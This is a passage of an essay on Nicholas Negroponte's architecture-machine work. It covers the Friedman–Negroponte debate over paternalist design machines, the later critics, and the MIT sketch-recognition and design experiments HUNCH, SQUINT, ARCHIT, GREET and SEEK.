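Negroponte keeps both loops but wants to replace the keyboard with conversation, and to connect a network of personal amplifiers to larger "host" machines. One of his examples is a roof that serves as the neighbors' terrace. To fill in the details, suppose a family asks its amplifier for a garden. In the private loop, the family's answers to questions about their evenings show that they mostly want to eat outdoors, so a terrace would do. Their plot has no room for one, but the host machine, which stores the geometry of all the houses, finds a flat roof next door. According to the neighbors' amplifier, only a laundry and a storeroom lie beneath it, so footsteps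 would bother nobody, and the neighbors would like some shelter over their front door. The family gets to use the roof and in return builds its new bedroom out over the neighbors' entrance, which keeps the rain off but blocks a little of the neighbors' light.

Households can also bargain in longer chains, with each giving something to the next and the last giving something to the first. Ordinary zoning allows few such bargains, because a rule against building over a neighbor's entrance applies whether or not the neighbor minds.

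Negroponte considers the outer loop much easier to build than the private one because it mainly requires geometry, known wishes and rules, although he grants that applying rules in context is hard. He also lets the host query other people's amplifiers directly. If the neighbors' amplifier answers that they won't mind the footsteps, it has made a decision for them, but having it ask them every time would remove much of the convenience.

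### Friedman's objection

In his introduction to the chapter, Friedman opposes machines that make such decisions. In his "paternalist" arrangement, a translator, who may be a designer or a computer, first learns about the resident and then makes decisions "with paternal benevolence". In the "nonpaternalist" arrangement, the machine records the resident's tentative decisions, warns of their likely effects and decides nothing, so it doesn't need to study the resident. Instead, the resident learns how the world will respond. Friedman's objection is practical as well as moral. He thinks the world is no simpler than a personality, but that its structure is easier to put into a machine.

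Negroponte replies briefly that the machine would need a learning period, during which it would make no judgments or decisions. It would ask "telling and revealing questions" and try to understand what the person means. He is right that a machine can learn about people without deciding for them, but he does not promise that it would still leave judgments and decisions to them after the learning period. Questions can also steer people, as he complains of ARCHIT, a program that persuaded its user not to have a dining room.

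The amplifier has no stake in the house, so in Negroponte's view it must act purely as an extension of the resident. He therefore worries that the intelligence it needs for conversation would bring in meanings of its own. He suggests that it could behave like a good teacher, who creates conditions in which pupils discover things for themselves. Such teachers show that intelligence and restraint can go together, but the comparison doesn't explain how to build restraint into a machine. Good teachers also usually have views about what their pupils should discover.

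Friedman's alternative is not neutral either, because whoever chose its measure of effort decided what residents ought to worry about. The measure counts walking, so someone who wants the kitchen far away because of the smell will still get a warning. A machine that only warns also never suggests anything. *Misfits and architecture machines* makes a related point about later design software, which does what its users ask. Designers who gave up on machines that interrupt and guess may have lost surprises that would have led them to new ideas. Friedman himself ends by calling for research on a mixture of the two arrangements.

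Still, people can do some of the design themselves without a machine that knows them. Negroponte reproduces a Hamburg newspaper advertisement for a home design competition that barred architects and architecture students. The advertisement supplied drawings of furniture, figures for estimating the cost and five tips from architects. These gave entrants a little technical competence, though the people who provided it knew nothing about them.

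Friedman and Negroponte worked together at MIT from 1973 to 1975 on Architecture-by-Yourself, a project to turn Friedman's graph method into a program for people with no training. Friedman told Vardouli in 2012 that he had tested a conversational program of Negroponte's by deliberately making mistakes ordinary people would make. "It got simply mad!" he said, and nobody could find out why, because the computer had kept no record. Members of the public whom the group brought in to plan with the machine could not keep up with it.

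These are memories from almost forty years later, and they include no figures. Present-day language models cope easily with users' mistakes, so the breakdown is little evidence of what a machine could do now. The problem with speed is more lasting, and it counts against Friedman's method as much as Negroponte's. Friedman concluded that people need time to think, and that a group planning a shared building needs about six months. He came to prefer full-size structures that people could rearrange themselves.

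### Critics outside the book

Negroponte faced skepticism from the start. He reports that most architects doubted whether his work had anything to do with architecture, while people who favored participation tended to see computer-aided design as a tool of the military-industrial complex. According to *Democratizing =(?) Innovating*, the essay collection he edited in 1975 documents a profession divided between enthusiasts and those who thought the computer a grave danger or, at best, irrelevant. Vardouli reports that at a 1971 conference in Manchester, where Negroponte and Friedman both spoke, the architecture critic Reyner Banham criticized participation itself, calling it one of those "ideas in good currency" and therefore dead.

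Vardouli asks whether the machine's paternalism replaces the architect's. She finds Negroponte's best defense in his description of the machine as a "personal interface (not translator)". On this view, a machine that had reached an understanding with the resident through long conversation would pass on the resident's wishes without reinterpreting them. She does not think his system could do this. The resident would sketch a plan, and the machine would reduce it to a graph much like Friedman's and generate alternatives from that. If the sketch showed a wide hallway that also served partly as a sitting room, the machine would have to treat it as one space or two, and every alternative would depend on that choice.

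The resident could correct any errors they noticed by redrawing the plan until the machine got it right. Vardouli's deeper objection is that people who are designing keep changing their minds about what the parts are, so a system that settles the parts first restricts them, however freely they can label and arrange the result. She still prefers Negroponte's ambition to the housing recommendation tools of 2012, which she regards as a step backward. Those tools relied on long questionnaires and on categories that a programmer had chosen.

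Halpern (2016), in *Inhuman Vision*, begins a political criticism with an experiment in the 1970 book. The group invited three African American men from public housing in Boston's South End to tell a computer what they wanted from planners. No computer could hold such a conversation, so a person secretly supplied the replies. Negroponte thought the men had said things they would probably not have told a white planner, because in their eyes the machine had no race and "surely had no prejudices". Halpern argues that the group turned racial conflict into evidence that computers were needed, and implied that personalized technology could help where social institutions had failed.

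Negroponte may well be right that the men spoke more freely, and planners could have learned from what they said. But the men were actually talking to a person, so the experiment is evidence about what people say when they think they are talking to a machine, and cannot show that a machine would be free of prejudice. Although Halpern discusses the 1975 book only in passing, her criticism fits its third chapter, where Negroponte blames bad housing on who designs it and says little about money, land or segregation. In his defense, he was not proposing a housing policy, and residents who won better housing would still want a say in its design.

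Halpern also emphasizes military funding. Her main case is the Aspen Movie Map, a simulated drive through a Colorado town, which dates from 1978, three years after the book. The Defense Department's research agency commissioned it. In the book's preface, Negroponte credits that agency with supporting computer graphics, and the Koch Trust with much of the research behind the book. The military funding is therefore better evidence about the laboratory than about the argument for residents. Vardouli suggests that the argument may have been useful to the laboratory, because an association with a radical like Friedman helped soften the military image of computing.

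Surveillance is a more serious problem for the book. In a passage from 1970 that Halpern quotes, Negroponte wanted machines to monitor "the propensity for change of the body politic" and look for people whose wishes differed from the group's, in order to serve them. Scott (2016), in *Outlaw Territories*, describes how architects of the 1960s and 1970s responded to urban unrest by taking on a role in "the biopolitical management of populations", or governing how whole populations live. The outer loop would be well suited to such management. To arrange the roof terrace, someone has to store what lies under the neighbors' roof and how much noise they tolerate, and the operator of the host machines would have this kind of information about every household. A zoning board also learns about people's homes, but mostly when they apply to build something. Negroponte does not say who would run the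 host machines or write their rules, or whether a household could stay out of the network.

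## The experiments: what HUNCH and the other programs did

Most residents who designed their own homes would draw badly and know little about computers, so a machine that helped them would have to make sense of rough sketches. The laboratory's most developed attempt at this was HUNCH, the subject of James Taggart's master's thesis, *Reading a sketch by HUNCH* (1973). Its users drew with a ballpoint pen on paper taped to a data tablet, a board that sensed the pen's position. Werner (2018) writes in *HUNCH 1972* that the equipment cost $40,000, and considers that low.

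Negroponte hoped to use programs to interpret what a person meant by a sketch, first as a flat figure, then as a solid object and then as architecture. In his examples, a program would recognize a square, then a cube, then that the person was a "new brutalist", a follower of the rough concrete style of the time. Most of the working programs dealt with flat figures.

### From pen strokes to lines

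The tablet reported the pen's position up to 200 times a second, and a sensor in the pen measured pressure from zero to fifty ounces. Because the readings came at regular intervals, HUNCH could calculate the pen's speed from the distance between consecutive points. A ten-minute sketch produced 3.6 million bits of data, at 30 bits per reading. Negroponte joked that the ultimate compression would reduce that much data about a drawing of a dog to "short-haired poodle that looks like Spiro" (presumably Agnew, then the vice president).

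HUNCH kept the data both as a list of readings in the order they arrived and as a grid of cells representing the paper. It marked every cell the pen had crossed. A squiggle that means "shade this" or "rub this out" is easier to find in the list, as a jerky movement of the hand, while an arrow is easier to recognize by its shape in the grid. To find where lines cross, a program using the list has to compare every line with every other, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 lines. With the grid, it only has to check whether a cell is already marked. HUNCH never altered these two records, so it could go back to them when a later guess failed.

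The group then reduced the points to a short list of lines, corners and curves. Christopher Herot's *Graphical Input Through Machine Recognition of Sketches* (1976) explains that a hand has to slow down to turn a corner, so a program called STRAIT looked for the places where the pen's speed reached a minimum and put straight lines between them.

STRAIT also used drawing speed to infer intention, on the assumption that people mean a quick line less literally than a slow one. Negroponte shows two squares as an example. HUNCH interpreted the first, drawn quickly and sloppily, as a square. It interpreted the second, drawn slowly and with apparent care, as an irregular figure with rounded corners, because it treated the bumps in a careful drawing as intentional.

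That assumption may be wrong for the people Negroponte wanted to help. A beginner may draw slowly from lack of confidence, in which case the wobbles are accidents. Negroponte knew that speed and pressure varied from person to person, so each new user first drew a few figures at faster and slower speeds to set HUNCH's parameters. He writes that HUNCH guessed the intended lines, curves and corners with "uncanny success", but he doesn't say how many users, sketches or errors there were. In one of his examples, HUNCH reduced a drawing of a cube from 150,000 bits of data to seven points, presumably the seven corners a viewer can see.

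At first the group deliberately left out curves. Negroponte thought people build with straight lines and right angles for deep physical and cultural reasons, and that freeing architects from the T-square would not change this. But visitors who tried HUNCH always put curves in their second sketch, if only to see what the machine would do. The group then added B-splines, which describe a smooth curve by a few control points that do not lie on the curve. Where the pen turned too gradually for a corner, or moved too carefully, STRAIT marked that stretch and a second program fitted a spline to it.

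### Loose ends

People seldom make their lines meet exactly, so a program has to guess which loose ends belong together. The group called this latching. The first version of STRAIT joined any two ends that lay within a fixed distance of each other. According to Herot, the results were often bizarre when part of a sketch was on a smaller scale, because a distance that suited the walls of a house was too large for its windows. A later version varied the distance with the pen's speed, on the theory that people who draw fast are less careful about where a line stops. Negroponte says that latching based on speed and pressure worked quite well until someone drew a small picture or a detail such as a window in a wall, when the window bars came out looking like starfish. In a cube sketch that Herot shows, the speed-based version joined a front corner to a back corner because the two were close together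 on the paper.

To avoid the mistake with the cube, a program would first have to work out how far away each corner was, but the group's program for finding depth needed latched lines as input. Negroponte illustrates the same circular problem with an arrow. Knowing that the lines form an arrow makes it easier to connect them correctly, but the arrow is easier to recognize once they are connected. Herot's solution was to make provisional guesses that later stages could revise. By 1973 the group was also looking for patterns, such as repetition and closed outlines, that suggest which ends belong together.

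Overtracing, or drawing over the same line several times, causes a similar problem, because designers do it both to emphasize a line and to correct it. Negroponte describes two simple remedies. The program can treat the newest line as erasing those beneath it, or read the recording backward so that recent lines count for more. He says both worked "with surprising success". Herot says the original HUNCH did not handle overtracing at all, so the two men were probably describing different versions. Negroponte also wanted to keep a record of the reworking, since a heavily redrawn wall may be one the designer is worried about.

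HUNCH had an advantage because it recorded the order in which lines were drawn. Suppose someone draws a horizon that passes behind a block. The pen stops at one edge of the block, lifts, and continues on the other side. A program with only the finished picture must piece together evidence that the two segments are one line, but HUNCH had a record that one was drawn right after the other. Another program used HUNCH's output to turn drawings of solid objects into three-dimensional descriptions. Negroponte credits it with "modest accuracy", and Herot says that lines outside the three main directions easily confused it.

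### Sketchpad and Alexander's objection

Negroponte intended HUNCH as an alternative to Sketchpad, the program Sutherland presented in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Sketchpad, a Man-Machine Graphical Communication System* (1963). A Sketchpad user explicitly specified lines, their endpoints and conditions such as two lines being parallel, and the program adjusted the drawing to fit. If the conditions conflicted, it came as close to satisfying them as it could. If they left something open, it produced a result anyway, which the user could accept or refine by adding conditions. In his introduction to the chapter, Coons considers this a conversation that was intelligent "at a first level".

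HUNCH applied some of the same conditions without being told to. If two lines were nearly parallel, for example, it could assume the person meant them to be parallel. Negroponte also wanted to preserve the roughness of a sketch, because a perfectly straight line on a screen can make a design look finished when the designer has hardly begun.

Negroponte was willing to use a great deal of computing to avoid asking for explicit instructions. For example, a program may need to determine whether a drawing is a plan (a horizontal slice through a building) or a section (a vertical one). The user could type P or S. Negroponte estimates that a program that inferred this from clues such as steps, trees and sloping roofs might make a good doctoral thesis and need five to ten seconds of fast computing. He admits that typing the letter would be easier, but he wants communication with the machine to need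 as little explanation as a conversation with a very good friend. He gives four reasons: being vague is part of designing, explicit exchanges are tedious, a listener's personal interpretation can lead to exciting ideas, and computer time should count as free.

The point about interpretation applies much better to a friend than to HUNCH. A friend who misunderstands a sketch may see a better house in it, but HUNCH's mistakes produced windows like starfish. The assumption about computer time was a reasonable forecast, since computing did become far cheaper, but the group had to work with the machines it had.

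Christopher Alexander, whose rules for design Negroponte criticizes in the first chapter, objected to computer graphics altogether. In a 1971 interview that Negroponte quotes, Alexander said that a good building depends on designers being at peace with themselves and thinking about smell, touch and what happens when people walk about in a place. He thought the "pretentiousness, insistence and complicatedness" of computer graphics destroyed this state of mind, even if the machine gave technical help, which he also doubted.

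Negroponte calls the interview "shocking and almost silly" and considers it paternalistic to prescribe a frame of mind. But he agrees that computer graphics was far too complicated, and he presents sketch recognition as something with which Alexander "might someday be at ease". This answers the charge of complication well, since the user needs only pen and paper. Whether it also answers the charge of insistence depends on how often the machine interrupts. The best evidence would be users' reactions, but Baker (1990), who reviewed the project in *Techniques For Dynamic Interactive Sketch Recognition* while developing a sketch recognizer for office documents, found no comment on whether users accepted the later, interactive version.

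### Herot's assessment

Herot's 1976 paper is more informative than the book about how well HUNCH worked. He writes that demonstrations for visitors were somewhat disconcerting because the program did not always interpret a sketch as the people watching did. He found it "still more alarming" that it worked better for some people's sketches than for others. The programmer had unintentionally built in one model of how people draw, which fit some users better than others. Herot was not sure that changing the parameters would fix this, or how to find the right values. He gives no figures either, but as a member of the group he had little reason to exaggerate HUNCH's failures.

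HUNCH's user model was very small, consisting mostly of settings for speed and pressure, and Werner notes that it could recognize only one user's pattern in a session. Negroponte was evidently right that people draw so differently that a machine needs to know whose sketch it is. Baker, however, considered speed and pressure unreliable signs of intention. He relied mainly on changes in the pen's direction and aimed for a system that would work the same way for everyone.

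Herot thought the machine needed information about what the person was drawing as well as about the person. He had explored this in his master's thesis, *Using context in sketch recognition* (1974). The user first told the program what kind of thing the sketch showed, as specifically as "suburban homes" or as generally as "tools". The program then used a stored description of that kind of thing to interpret the lines. To find a room, for instance, it looked for walls among the lines HUNCH had found. If a wall was missing, it might have to run the line finder again, in case the first run had wrongly discarded a line.

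An early mistake could spoil everything after it. If the program took the edge of a table for a wall (the example is not Herot's), it would later have to detect the error, undo the match and try something else. Herot's preliminary version could do little, yet it "consumed enormous amounts of computer time and memory". Any attempt to extend it led to the same vast problems that researchers in machine vision and natural language were facing, and the group decided that working on these would take it too far from its original purpose.

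The new system instead let the user correct the machine. Its program looked for lines and curves while the person was drawing. Besides speed, it measured "bentness", how far a short stretch of the drawn line departs from a straight line between its ends. It used bentness to locate corners and speed to help decide whether the person had intended them. Whenever the pen was idle, other programs worked on latching and overtracing, and the user could then edit the result. Herot also planned to have the system learn from these edits, so that it would find corners more readily if a user kept adding them and less readily if the user kept deleting them.

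Herot describes this as a return to "a more modest interactive approach", and it fell short of the book's aim because a person who has to move a misplaced corner is giving the machine an explicit instruction. Still, the person could sketch freely first and correct the drawing afterward, instead of naming each line as in Sketchpad. The planned learning was also close to what Negroponte had asked for. The passive HUNCH had little chance to learn from its mistakes because nobody routinely corrected it.

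### SQUINT and ARCHIT

The group tried two ways of finding out what residents need. SQUINT was meant to do this without asking questions, by using HUNCH to read a plan people drew of their current house. Negroponte observed that beginners are bad at scale and their drawings often run off the edge of the paper, but they are very good at showing which rooms are next to each other, which is what the program needed.

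SQUINT worked on the grid, starting at the edges of the paper and "flooding" empty cells until it reached the outline of the house. The grid was coarse enough to keep the flood from leaking in through the doors and windows. The cells left unflooded were the house, and a similar search then moved from room to room inside. This produced a graph of which spaces connected, which other programs used to generate alternative plans. Negroponte hoped that these plans would start a conversation. For example, a resident might reject one because the kitchen was too far from the garden, and so reveal something that had not come up in questioning.

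SQUINT showed that a program could get a useful description of a house from an amateur's drawing, though it once misread a single step between two levels and inferred that everyone in the house had to walk through the guest closet. Herot says a HUNCH program that also found rooms worked well on simple plans of the kind the programmer expected, but less well on odd-shaped rooms and doubtful doorways. Negroponte describes no conversation that followed from the alternative plans, so the more important half of the idea remained untested. He also suggests that people who draw the outside of their home first probably live in detached houses, while those who draw room by room probably live in apartments. He calls this "a rather wild guess" and reports no attempt to check it.

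ARCHIT, the 1971 program that led a user to give up a formal dining room, relied on direct questions. After the user said that the family wanted formal meals twelve times a year, the program told the user to keep the earlier answers in mind and asked whether a separate dining area was needed. Negroponte complains that the program did not account for the fact that Carol, the family's cook, might be happy to be away from everybody. He was working on a better example but did not have one to present.

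One conversation cannot show how strongly such questions influence people, since this user may never have wanted a dining room. To test this fairly, researchers would need to ask people what they wanted before they used the program, and give some of them a version that recommended a separate room.

### GREET and SEEK

GREET, a doorway meant to recognize people, came from Mark Lavin's 1973 master's thesis. Lavin did not want people to have to speak or touch anything, because if they had to, they might as well carry a key. The doorway was to use 280 photocells to record a person's profile and a platform to measure weight, stride and foot size. None of these measurements identifies anyone alone, but together they might distinguish one person from the hundred or two hundred already in its records.

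Negroponte preferred to have the program reason from a few revealing measurements. If the profile showed a man carrying a plank, his measured weight would be too high, but the program could still rule out anyone who weighed more than the two together. If it was snowing, the program should allow for heavy shoes. If a room had only one door, someone who had just gone in was unlikely to enter again. These rules are sensible, but the project was "curtailed prematurely", and Negroponte gives no recognition rate. Even a perfect GREET would only have identified who had come in, and the house would still have needed a way to determine what that person wanted.

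SEEK was the best known of these experiments. The group showed it from September to November 1970 in the *Software* exhibition at the Jewish Museum in New York. A colony of gerbils lived in a large glass box with 500 two-inch metal-plated cubes (Werner says 480) and a computer-controlled arm. Studio International (1970) described the gerbils knocking the cubes about and the machine stacking them into "fairly orderly structures". The arm straightened any cube that a gerbil had pushed slightly out of line. If a cube had moved a long way, the arm straightened it in its new place, on the assumption that the gerbils wanted it there.

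This rule is much like the one HUNCH used for sketches, which treated some irregularities as accidents and others as intentional. Negroponte says that the resulting arrangement "reflected the way the little animals used the place". The blocks did end up roughly where the gerbils had pushed them, but a gerbil that knocks over a stack on its way somewhere else is not expressing a preference about where the blocks should go, and it cannot correct a machine that treats the accident as one. SEEK achieved its stated purpose of showing how a machine could handle a mismatch between its model of the world and the world itself, but it did not show whether the gerbils were better off. The interviewer in Negroponte's *Terms and Conditions* quotes a description of SEEK that says it "tended to kill the gerbils".

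AI models that accept images can now read rough sketches far better than HUNCH could. Given a photograph of a hand-drawn house plan, they can usually recognize it as a plan and identify what many of the rooms are for, because their training has supplied much of the general knowledge that Herot had no practical way to build in. But a photograph does not record where the pen slowed down or which line came first, so a model given only the photograph misses some of the signs of doubt that Negroponte wanted a machine to detect.
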